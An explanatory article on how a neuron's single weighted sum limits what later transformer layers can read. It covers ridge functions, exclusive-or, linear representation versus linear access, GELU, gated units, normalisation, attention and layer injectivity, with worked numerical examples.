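# How neuron pre-activations limit what later layers can read

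## What a neuron computes and what reads its output

An artificial neural network computes its output through a chain of simple arithmetic steps, carried out by units called neurons, using constants set by training on data. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a separate constant, adds up the products and one further constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. That sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron's output depends on the input only through the pre-activation, so anything that reads only the output can get no other information about the input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have drawn many conclusions from this fact, mainly about the form in which networks store information, but they disagree about how much it implies.

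### One input through one neuron

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. For each input, such as a sentence, a layer holds a list of numbers called its activation vector. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the numbers, such as equal amounts of the first and second and none of the third.

Call the incoming activation vector x. The neuron has one weight for each number in x, and these weights form a vector w of the same length. It also has a bias b, a constant that does not depend on the input. The pre-activation is

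z = w·x + b,

where w·x means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The activation function φ then turns z into the neuron's output, φ(z). One common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Many language models use smoother relatives of it, such as GELU and Swish. (Usage varies a little. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, gives the name "preactivation" to the weighted sum before the bias enters.)

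For x = (2, 1, −1), w = (1, 2, 1) and b = −1, the weighted sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Adding the bias gives z = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the first entry of x changes from 2 to −2, the weighted sum drops to −1, z is −2, and the neuron outputs zero.

The bias b sets how large the weighted sum must be for the neuron to start responding. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains this with the oldest activation function, a step function that outputs one when the weighted sum reaches −b and zero otherwise. In the example, this threshold is 1. A ReLU neuron has the same threshold, but its output grows as the weighted sum rises above it.

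The next layer receives φ(z) multiplied by the neuron's output weights. These weights form a vector u, with one entry for each dimension of the output space, so the neuron's whole contribution is φ(z) times u. For example, if u = (0.5, 0, −1) and φ(z) = 2, the neuron adds (1, 0, −2). A different input can change φ(z) but not u. In the usual shorthand, the neuron reads along the direction w and writes along the direction u.

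### The residual stream

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, a neuron's output is added to a shared running total. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the initial vector that represents the token, and every layer adds its result to it. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which consist of neurons. If the neuron in the worked example were in a transformer, it would read (2, 1, −1) from the stream, and adding its output would change the stream to (3, 1, −3). The original input is still part of that sum, so a later layer receives more information than this one neuron's output.

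Several papers distinguish a neuron's read side from its write side, under different names. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls w a key and u a value, and conjectures that the key captures a pattern in the text while the value represents the tokens that tend to follow it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) calls the input weights "readers" and the output weights the "writer". The arithmetic is the same in each case. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a feed-forward layer's output as the sum of φ(z) times u over all its neurons, plus a constant vector, with typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

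Suppose a later neuron has input weights w′ = (0, 1, −1). The first neuron's output vector gives w′·u = 1, so its activation of 2 adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the later neuron's weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights: they connect two layers directly, however many layers lie between. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write out the whole tally. Every earlier neuron, attention output, embedding and bias s contributes a fixed vector u_s at some strength c_s, and the later neuron's pre-activation is

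z = (sum over s of c_s (w·u_s)) / Z + b,

where Z is a rescaling factor. They found that most of the products w·u_s are close to zero. They then ranked the contributors to each neuron by how much the contribution varies across inputs, kept the top few, and replaced all the others with their average values. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, small subsets were enough to keep the neuron's activation close to its original value. Doing this in every layer at once left the models' ability to predict text largely unchanged, provided the cuts were moderate. So a neuron's single number seems to depend mostly on a few upstream components. That is a finding about wiring, and it leaves open what, if anything, those components mean.

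### Where real transformers depart from the simple picture

The factor Z comes from normalisation, which the worked example left out. Before a layer reads the stream, the model typically centres the vector and divides it by the standard deviation of its entries, so the scaling depends on every entry. The neuron then takes a weighted sum of the normalised vector.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, argues that adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not simply shift the stream ten layers later by v, or by any simple function of v, because each layer in between responds to the change through its own normalisation and activation functions. The note concludes that the architecture alone does not justify methods that add or read directions, so they must be judged by their results. It also denies that what a feed-forward layer adds to the stream is linear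 in its neurons' activations, but its formula places the normalisation after the output weights. In the GPT-style design that Knittel and Pfister describe, normalisation comes before the input weights, and a neuron's contribution to the stream is exactly φ(z) times u. The note's broader warning about effects across many layers still holds.

Many recent models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe how these neurons take two weighted sums of the same vector, pass one through Swish or GELU, and multiply the result by the other. Each neuron reads along two directions and writes along one. Because the sum that skips this function can be negative, the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. This loosens the limit but doesn't remove it, because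 the neuron still scales its output vector by a single number, now computed from two weighted sums.

A neuron can write a different direction from the one it reads. Gerstner and Schütze compared the two using the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the worked example, the cosine between w and u is about −0.18, so that neuron writes a direction nearly unrelated to the one it reads. Across 12 models, neurons that reinforce a direction they read were most prominent in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that remove it.

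### Features, and the two directions that belong to each

Researchers want to know where in an activation vector a network keeps facts about its input, and they describe these facts in terms of features. The term has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second is any property that humans understand, but a network could pick up a chemical regularity that no human has noticed yet. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This is the definition they had in mind, though they admit it is slightly circular. To study what a later layer can read, it is enough to define a feature more neutrally, as a property of the input whose value the network may represent, such as whether the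 text is in French. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng use a similar definition in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), where a feature is a function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not any model represents it.

A feature can have two different directions associated with it. Its representation direction is the vector that, scaled by the feature's value, is added to the activation vector when the feature is present. Its readout direction is the weight vector that a later neuron, or a researcher's probe, uses to recover that value. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose their representation directions are (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then produces 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading cat with its own representation direction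 gives 5 instead of 2, because happy contributes 3 to the result. Reading it with (1, −1) gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2. The readout direction for cat has to be at right angles to the representation direction of happy, but it does not have to point the same way as cat's own representation direction.

### Linear representation and linear access

The two directions go with two separate claims about a layer, which Garg and colleagues define as follows.

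Linear representation holds if there are fixed vectors a₁, …, aₘ, one for each feature, such that the activation vector for every input equals z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is now the value of feature i. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be a weighted sum, so the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text.

A feature is linearly accessible over a set of inputs, within an error ε, if a single weight vector bᵢ recovers the feature's value zᵢ from the activation vector x of every input in the set, so that |bᵢ·x − zᵢ| < ε. Adding a constant bias to bᵢ·x gives it the same form as what a neuron computes before its activation function.

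Researchers have often treated these as one claim. Garg and colleagues quote a passage from the 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues write that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". A small case shows why that does not follow in general. Put three features into two dimensions, with representation directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose that at most one of them is active at a time, at any positive strength. A reader free to use any procedure can always tell which is active and how strongly: (4, 0) is the first at strength 4, and (4, 4) is the third. But a weighted sum that reads the third feature exactly must give zero on every multiple of (1, 0) and every multiple of (0, 1). That forces both weights to zero, and then it gives zero on (1, 1) too. A bias does not rescue it. (Storing more features than a layer has dimensions goes by the name of superposition.)

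The converse also fails. If a layer holds (t, t²) for some feature t, a linear readout with weights (1, 0) recovers t exactly, yet the layer's activation vector is not t times any fixed direction. The representation becomes linear if t² is counted as a second feature, and Elhage and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is used for both claims and several others. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states only the representation claim, that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that their definitions often differ. They also separate both claims from the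 question of whether the network uses a feature, since a weighted sum may recover a feature from a layer even though nothing later in the network relies on it.

### What researchers hope to gain

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the ambition behind this work as reading a neural network the way one reads a computer program. Every neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so no single neuron's pre-activation can expose a feature that weighted sums cannot. If later layers could use only what weighted sums expose, researchers could search only for directions and ignore more complicated encodings. However, several neurons or several layers may together extract what one neuron cannot. In practice, linear representation suggests that one can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, while linear access suggests that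 one can monitor a feature with a simple probe.

A large product of write and read directions is weak evidence that the network makes good use of the connection between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and examined how it completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that connection had an effect, it made the prediction worse. The paper attributes such connections to the crowding of many features into a narrow stream. It also rewrote the model as direct connections and found that deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats.

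Researchers hold three views on what this implies about how networks store features. The first is that each feature is a single direction, which the next layer picks out with a weighted sum. The second is that some features need a shape spread over several dimensions. For example, Lee and colleagues review studies in which some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The third and most sceptical view is that networks don't work in units of directions or shapes, so even a complete catalogue of them would describe the wrong thing.

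## What one weighted sum keeps and discards

The three views disagree about how networks store features, but they agree on what a single neuron can read, because that follows from the formula z = w·x + b. The formula limits which inputs a neuron can distinguish, whatever its activation function. It also limits which yes/no questions can be answered from the neuron's output, and this second limit depends on the activation function's shape.

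### Inputs that share a pre-activation

A ReLU neuron with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1 has the pre-activation z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. The input (1, 0) gives z = 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, (2, 2) gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and (0, −2) gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The neuron outputs 1 each time, so it is impossible to tell from this output alone which of the three inputs produced it.

All three points lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 2, as do infinitely many others with the same output. Two inputs x and x′ have the same weighted sum exactly when w·(x − x′) = 0, that is, when their difference is perpendicular to w. Here (1, 2) is perpendicular to w, so adding it to (1, 0) to get (2, 2), or subtracting it to get (0, −2), leaves the weighted sum unchanged. When x has three entries, the inputs that share a weighted sum fill a plane. When it has d entries, they fill a flat set of d − 1 dimensions, called a hyperplane.

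Each input also splits into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The part along w is (w·x)/(w·w) times w, which for all three inputs is 2/5 × (2, −1) = (0.8, −0.4). The perpendicular parts are (0.2, 0.4), (1.2, 2.4) and (−0.8, −1.6), all multiples of (1, 2), and they don't affect the output. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, a neuron keeps the coordinate along w and drops the 999 perpendicular to it.

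A feature affects the weighted sum only through w·a, the dot product of the weights with the feature's representation direction a. In the example, a feature along (1, 2) adds nothing, however strong it is. Features along (1, 0) and (0, −2) each add 2 per unit of strength, so you can't tell from the sum which of them is active.

This argument covers every input the arithmetic allows, but a trained network receives only some of them. If every activation vector it receives has the form (t, t²), a neuron with weights (1, 0) loses no information, because t determines t². Correlations have a similar but weaker effect. If most legal texts in the data are in English, a neuron that responds to "legal" also carries some evidence about language, even if its weights are at right angles to the direction for English. A neuron with w·a = 0 can therefore be statistically associated with a feature even though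 it doesn't respond to the feature itself.

### Ridge functions

Mathematicians call a function of a single weighted sum a ridge function. The name comes from *Optimal reconstruction of a function from its projections* (Logan and Shepp, 1975), which used it for functions on the plane of the form ρ(x cos θ + y sin θ). The height of such a function's graph varies in the direction θ and stays constant at right angles to it, as on a long ridge. The paper studies X-ray tomography, where each measurement adds up an object's density along a line. Measurements from a finite number of angles fit many densities. Logan and Shepp chose the density whose square has the smallest integral and proved that it is a sum of ridge functions, one for each angle.

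*Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (Ismailov, 2020) defines a ridge function, in any number of dimensions, as a function of the form g(a·x). Such a function is constant on each of the parallel hyperplanes a·x = c. A neuron's output is a ridge function in which a is the weight vector w and g combines the bias and the activation function.

The definition makes it easy to show that some functions are beyond any single neuron, whatever its activation function. The product x₁x₂ is one. A ridge function of two variables has to stay constant along some straight line through (1, 1), but the product changes along every such line. Two neurons that square their weighted sums are enough, however, because

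x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Logan and Shepp prove more generally that, for any n different directions in the plane, every polynomial of degree n − 1 in two variables is a sum of n ridge polynomials, one in each direction. A few neurons in the same layer may therefore be enough to compute a function that no single neuron can.

### What the weights, the bias and ReLU each do

The weights alone determine which inputs share a weighted sum. Multiplying w by 3 triples the sums but leaves the hyperplanes where they are. Only a change in the direction of w regroups the inputs. The bias adds the same constant to every sum, so it moves the threshold without regrouping the inputs. Lowering b from −1 to −3 raises the threshold on 2x₁ − x₂ from 1 to 3, and the three inputs from the example then give z = −1 and an output of zero.

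ReLU discards more. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, writes it as the pre-activation times a gate, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. While the gate is 1, the output equals z, so different hyperplanes still give different outputs. When the gate is 0, that distinction disappears too. With b = −1, the inputs (0, 0), (0, 5) and (−10, 0) have pre-activations of −1, −6 and −21, and the neuron outputs zero for each. An output of zero shows only that 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, a condition that half of the whole space meets. (Some researchers take the regions in which a particular set of neurons is on, rather than directions, as the basic unit of analysis.)

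The bias loses no information by itself, but with ReLU it determines how much of the weighted sum is passed on. A strongly negative bias prevents small contributions from unrelated features from activating the neuron, but it also prevents weak instances of the feature the neuron responds to from activating it.

### Thresholds before and after the activation function

Suppose a later component answers a yes/no question, such as whether the text is in French, answering yes when the neuron's output exceeds a threshold t. We call an activation function increasing if a larger pre-activation never gives a smaller output. ReLU, the step function and tanh are all increasing in this sense.

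Let x be an input that gets a yes and x′ one that gets a no, with pre-activations z and z′. Then φ(z) > t ≥ φ(z′), so z > z′, because z ≤ z′ would give φ(z) ≤ φ(z′). Every input that gets a yes therefore has a larger pre-activation than every input that gets a no. The bias is the same for all inputs, so the weighted sum is also larger, and a threshold on it sorts the inputs in the same way. In the running example, the output exceeds 3 exactly when 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 4.

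Garg and colleagues prove this as a corollary. They use it to extend their limit on how many features a layer can make readable, so that the limit also covers readers with a bias and an increasing activation function. It also means that if a ReLU neuron can detect a feature, a linear probe with a threshold can detect it too. However, a linear probe can't always reproduce the neuron's exact output. For z = −1, 0 and 1, ReLU gives 0, 0 and 1, and no weighted sum of the input with a constant added matches all three values.

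Adding more neurons in a chain doesn't remove this limit. If a second ReLU neuron receives only the first one's output, its output either never falls or never rises as z grows, so a threshold on it is still a threshold on w·x. To get past the limit, a network needs several neurons in parallel, a path from the original input to the later neuron, or an activation function that both rises and falls.

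### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, is the standard example of a function that a single threshold on a weighted sum cannot compute. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) illustrates it with two poker players who cannot tie, so exactly one of them wins. The same review says the example helped end the first wave of AI research, after critics showed that the perceptron, a threshold neuron from the late 1950s, could not represent it. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) credit Minsky and Papert with the general result that a single layer of such neurons classifies data correctly only if a hyperplane separates the classes.

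The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* set out the proof, which uses four inequalities. Here 1 means true and 0 means false, and the neuron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least zero.

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b < 0.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, the right-hand side is positive, which contradicts the fourth inequality. An increasing activation function doesn't remove the contradiction, because a threshold on its output is equivalent to a threshold on the weighted sum. Fitting the exact values by least squares also fails. The study notes *Deep feedforward networks* point out that the best linear fit has both weights at zero and outputs ½ for every input.

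Two ReLU neurons can compute the XOR of two 0/1 inputs if a later weighted sum combines them as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A single neuron can also compute it by squaring its pre-activation, with weights (1, −1) and no bias.

| Input | Exclusive-or | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Two neurons combined | (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
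| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both ReLU neurons have the same weights, (1, 1), and differ only in their biases, so both depend on the inputs only through x₁ + x₂. This sum is enough to determine exclusive-or, which is true exactly when the sum equals 1. A single ReLU neuron fails because exclusive-or requires an output that rises and then falls as the sum grows from 0 to 2, and a ReLU's output can't do both. Exclusive-or on these four points therefore tests only the limit that comes from increasing activation functions. The product x₁x₂ over all numbers is subject to the hyperplane limit, which changing the activation function doesn't remove.

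The two-neuron solution works only near the points it was built for. It gives more than ½ only in the stripe where x₁ + x₂ lies between ½ and 1½. If any positive number counts as true, (0, 5) should give true, but the formula gives 5 − 8 = −3. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) describes the same weakness in a trained network with two hidden ReLU neurons. The network joined the two "true" regions into a stripe and did not extrapolate correctly beyond the training data.

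In a transformer, one ReLU neuron can be enough to let a later neuron read exclusive-or, because the first neuron's output is added to a stream that still contains the input. If we ignore normalisation, a neuron with weights (1, 1), bias −1 and output vector (−1, −1) is active only for the input (1, 1). There it outputs 1, which changes the stream from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and it leaves the other three inputs unchanged. A later neuron with weights (1, 1) then computes a weighted sum of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is their exclusive-or.

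*Biologically Inspired Oscillating Activation Functions Can Bridge the Performance Gap* (2021) explains which activation functions let a single neuron compute exclusive-or. If the function equals zero at only one pre-activation, the boundary between positive and negative outputs is a single hyperplane. Exclusive-or needs two boundaries, so the function needs at least two zeros. (The paper's claim that all previously known activation functions need two hidden layers for exclusive-or is wrong, since the two ReLU neurons in the table form one hidden layer.) In *Growing Cosine Unit* (2021), single neurons trained with the functions z·cos(z) and z − z³/2 learned exclusive-or exactly. *PReLU* (2024) used a ReLU variant that multiplies negative pre-activations by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. At a slope of −1, the function is the absolute value of z, which falls and then rises,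 so a single neuron can compute exclusive-or as |x₁ − x₂|. A single layer succeeded in every run over a wide range of learning rates.

A search can fail to find a combination of neurons even when one exists that would solve the task. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) used an evolutionary search to look for networks that solve exclusive-or together with a second, conflicting task. With tanh neurons, the score on exclusive-or stuck at 75%, or three of the four cases, with no variance. With the activation function sin(πz/2), which gives 0, 1 and 0 at sums of 0, 1 and 2, the search succeeded. According to the paper, several tanh neurons can produce the required rise and fall, and a test with a different optimiser confirmed this. The plateau is therefore much stronger evidence of a limit in evolutionary search than of a limit in what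 tanh networks can compute.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU (the standard form of Swish) are not increasing everywhere. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For large positive z, Φ(z) is close to 1, so the output is close to z. For very negative z, Φ(z) is so close to zero that the product is too. For moderately negative z, the output is further below zero, so as z increases the output first falls and then rises.

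*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the slope of GELU as Φ(z) + z·g(z), where g is the bell curve of the normal distribution. The slope is zero at z ≈ −0.752, where GELU has its minimum of about −0.170. It crosses zero only once, because it falls from near zero on the far left to −0.128 at z = −√2, rises to 1.128 at z = √2, and then falls towards 1. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), also has a minimum below zero. Solving for it numerically gives about −0.278 at z ≈ −1.278.

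The hyperplane limit is the same for ReLU and GELU, since both are functions of z alone, but they treat negative pre-activations differently. ReLU maps all of them to zero, while GELU maps pairs of them to the same output. For example, z = −1.5 and z = −0.25 both give about −0.100.

The dip is also enough for exclusive-or. A GELU neuron with weights (2, 2) and bias −2.75 has a pre-activation of −2.75 for (0, 0), −0.75 for the two mixed inputs and 1.25 for (1, 1). Its outputs are about −0.01, −0.17 and 1.12, so the output is below −0.1 exactly when the two inputs differ. This test relies on negative outputs. For any t of zero or more, GELU and SiLU exceed t exactly when z exceeds some fixed number, because both are negative for negative z and increasing for positive z. Garg and colleagues' threshold result for increasing functions therefore still holds for a reader that only tests for outputs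 above zero.

It is unclear how much trained networks gain from the dip. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest that curvature and non-monotonicity may make complicated functions easier to approximate, and GELU did beat ReLU in their image tests, with errors of 7.89% against 8.16% on CIFAR-10 and 20.74% against 21.77% on CIFAR-100. But GELU is also smoother than ReLU, so these tests don't show whether the dip or the smoothness produced the modest gains. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) gives some reason to treat the dip as a minor correction. It proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can efficiently learn a single neuron if its activation function has a dominating linear or monotone part, and finds that all the commonly used non-monotone functions meet this condition. The proof assumes that the correct answers come from such a neuron.

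### Gated units

A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x, p = w·x and q = v·x, which changes the hyperplane limit. The SwiGLU version outputs Swish(p) × q. Two inputs that agree on both sums still give the same output. But if x has d entries, the inputs that share a given pair of sums fill a flat set of only d − 2 dimensions, one fewer than a hyperplane, unless w and v are parallel.

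The unit still outputs one number, so it also merges inputs that differ in p and q, but these inputs no longer lie on straight lines. If ReLU replaces Swish to keep the numbers round, and p = x₁ and q = x₂, then the inputs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all give 6, and they lie on a curve. The unit also has no fixed readout direction. When x₁ is 0, x₂ has no effect on the output, and when x₁ is 2, the output changes by twice as much as x₂.

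Without Swish, the output would be the product p × q, which two squaring neurons could compute because it equals ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)². With Swish, a single unit can solve exclusive-or even without a bias. If both weight vectors are (−1, 1), the output is about 0.27 for (1, 0), 0.73 for (0, 1) and exactly 0 for the other two inputs, so a threshold of 0.2 separates them.

When the next layer consists of ReLU neurons, each neuron can use a feature only through a single weighted sum. This is one argument for expecting networks to represent features as directions, since a weighted sum can read a feature stored that way. The argument is weaker for the many recent models that use gated units, because a gated unit can compute directly with some combinations of two sums.

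### Normalisation

Transformers typically centre the stream and divide it by its standard deviation before a neuron reads it, so the hyperplane argument applies exactly to the normalised vector but not to the stream itself.

Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −1, 0) and bias −1, and the stream holds (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (2, −1, −1), which has a weighted sum of 3. The standard deviation is √2, so z = 3/1.41 − 1 ≈ 1.12. Adding 9 to the third entry, which has a weight of zero, leaves the weighted sum at 3 but raises the standard deviation to √14. The pre-activation falls to 3/3.74 − 1 ≈ −0.20, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. A change to the stream at right angles to w can therefore still affect the neuron by changing the standard deviation, which affects every neuron in the layer.

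The neuron in the example now responds when x₁ − x₂ exceeds the standard deviation of the entries, so the threshold set by its bias rises as other features increase that deviation. With a bias of zero, the threshold stays at zero, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of z.

Normalisation also discards a vector's overall scale and any constant added to every entry. The vectors (3, 0, 0) and (7, 1, 1) become identical after it, because the second is twice the first with 1 added to each entry. No neuron in that layer can distinguish them, although the stream still carries the difference.

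### Attention as a reader

Attention layers read the same stream differently. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors from each token's normalised vector: a query, a key and a value. Every entry in these vectors is a weighted sum, so the hyperplane limit applies to each entry by itself. The head then scores each earlier token by multiplying that token's key by the current token's query, entry by entry, and adding the products.

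The score is thus a sum of products, each multiplying a weighted sum of the current token's vector by a weighted sum of the earlier token's vector. For a fixed current token, the score is a single weighted sum of the earlier token's vector, with weights set by the current token. Suppose that queries and keys are copies of the token vectors. If the current token is (1, 0), the earlier tokens (1, 5) and (1, −3) both score 1. If the current token is (0, 1), they score 5 and −3. The hyperplanes of equal score change direction with the query, so two earlier tokens that score the same from one position in the text may score differently from another.

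The product of a query and a key can compare two tokens in one step. If a feature is 1 or −1 in each token, and the query and key both read it, the score is 1 when the two values match and −1 when they differ. This is exclusive-or with the outputs reversed, which no single weighted sum of the two values can produce.

The head then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This step keeps the order of the scores, and raising one token's score while the others stay the same always raises its weight. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

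Finally, the head averages the tokens' values using these attention weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream. Keys and values are computed with separate weight matrices, so a feature can affect one without affecting the other. A feature at right angles to all the key weights doesn't affect how much attention its token gets, but the head can still copy it to the current position if another feature gives that token a high score.

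## How much a whole layer keeps

One pre-activation fixes only one coordinate of the input, but the pre-activations of a whole layer can together determine the input completely. The neuron from the last section, with weights (2, −1) and bias −1, gives the same output for (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, −2). Suppose the layer also contains a neuron with weights (1, 1) and no bias. Its pre-activations for these inputs are 1, 4 and −2, which distinguish the three. The two pre-activations together determine any input, because z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ give x₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + 1)/3 and x₂ = z₂ − x₁.

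In n dimensions, n weighted sums are enough to recover the input if no weight vector is a linear combination of the others. The matrix W with these weight vectors as its rows is then invertible, and its inverse turns the sums back into the input. An injective, or one-to-one, function always gives different outputs for different inputs, so it loses no information.

Whether a layer stays one-to-one after the activation function depends on the function. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, note that tanh and leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero) are one-to-one, so a layer using either one stays one-to-one if its weights lose nothing. ReLU is not one-to-one. In the two-neuron example, the inputs (0, −2) and (−1, −4) have pre-activations (1, −2) and (1, −5), and ReLU turns both into (1, 0).

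### ReLU layers need twice as many neurons

Puthawala and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer can be one-to-one on all of n-dimensional space only if it has at least 2n neurons. Counting active neurons shows why. Suppose an input x is so far from the origin that the biases don't affect which neurons are active, and that no w·x is exactly zero. Near x, only the neurons with positive w·x are active, and distinguishing x from nearby inputs takes at least n of them. At −x every w·x changes sign, so those neurons are off and the layer needs at least n others.

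Giving every neuron a partner with the opposite weights meets this minimum. The layer then applies both W and −W, and because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

the next layer can recover each weighted sum by subtraction. With the weights (2, −1), (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (−1, −1) and no biases, (0, −2) gives the outputs (2, 0, 0, 2) and (−1, −4) gives (2, 0, 0, 5). The same subtraction works for GELU and SiLU, as their formulas show, although the minimum of 2n is a result about ReLU.

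Neurons with negative biases can help make a layer one-to-one, although the paper states that they cannot. If a neuron has bias −1 and its partner has bias 1, their pre-activations are still z and −z, so subtracting their outputs still recovers z.

Doubling is not enough if the weights are random. For independent, normally distributed weights, Puthawala and colleagues show that as n grows, the probability that the layer is one-to-one goes to 0 with at most 3.3n neurons and to 1 with at least 10.5n. A transformer's feed-forward layer typically has 4n neurons, which falls between these bounds, and its trained weights are not random. It also doesn't have to handle every possible vector. A ReLU layer whose pre-activations equal its input is one-to-one on vectors whose entries are all positive, and a real layer may likewise be one-to-one on the inputs it actually receives.

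### What the residual stream carries past a layer

Because a transformer adds each neuron's output to the residual stream, a neuron with output vector u changes the stream only along u. The part of the stream at right angles to u passes through unchanged, whether or not the neuron read it.

The sum can still lose information, because the output may cancel part of the input. For a single ReLU neuron, and ignoring normalisation, it is possible to say exactly when this happens. If we read the new stream with the neuron's own weights and bias, we get

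z + (w·u) × ReLU(z).

This equals z when z is negative and (1 + w·u)z when z is positive. If w·u is greater than −1, the result determines z, and subtracting ReLU(z) times u restores the original stream. If w·u is −1 or less, some different inputs produce the same output.

The neuron in the first section's worked example had w = (1, 2, 1), b = −1 and u = (0.5, 0, −1), so w·u = −0.5. It changed (2, 1, −1) to (3, 1, −3). Applying w and b to the new vector gives 3 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 1. Dividing by 1 + w·u = 0.5 gives z = 2, and subtracting 2u recovers (2, 1, −1). The neuron that made exclusive-or readable had w·u = −2. It moved (1, 1) to (0, 0), where another input already was, so no later layer could tell the two inputs apart.

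### Different prompts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same vector for the last token after the final layer. A prompt here is the sequence of tokens that a model receives. The result holds even though normalisation, attention and activation functions all map some different vectors to the same one.

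The theorem covers transformers in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in most current language models. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random starting weights from a distribution with a density (such as the normal distribution), and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. GELU and SiLU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because of its kink at zero. All 18 models in the paper's survey use qualifying functions.

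The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, like a curve on a plane. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For example, if the prompts first differ at a token before the last, an attention head can copy that token's value to the end. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the exceptional weights for all pairs still have zero volume, and random starting weights avoid them. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost nowhere flattens a region that has volume. You can still build an exception by giving two tokens the same embedding.

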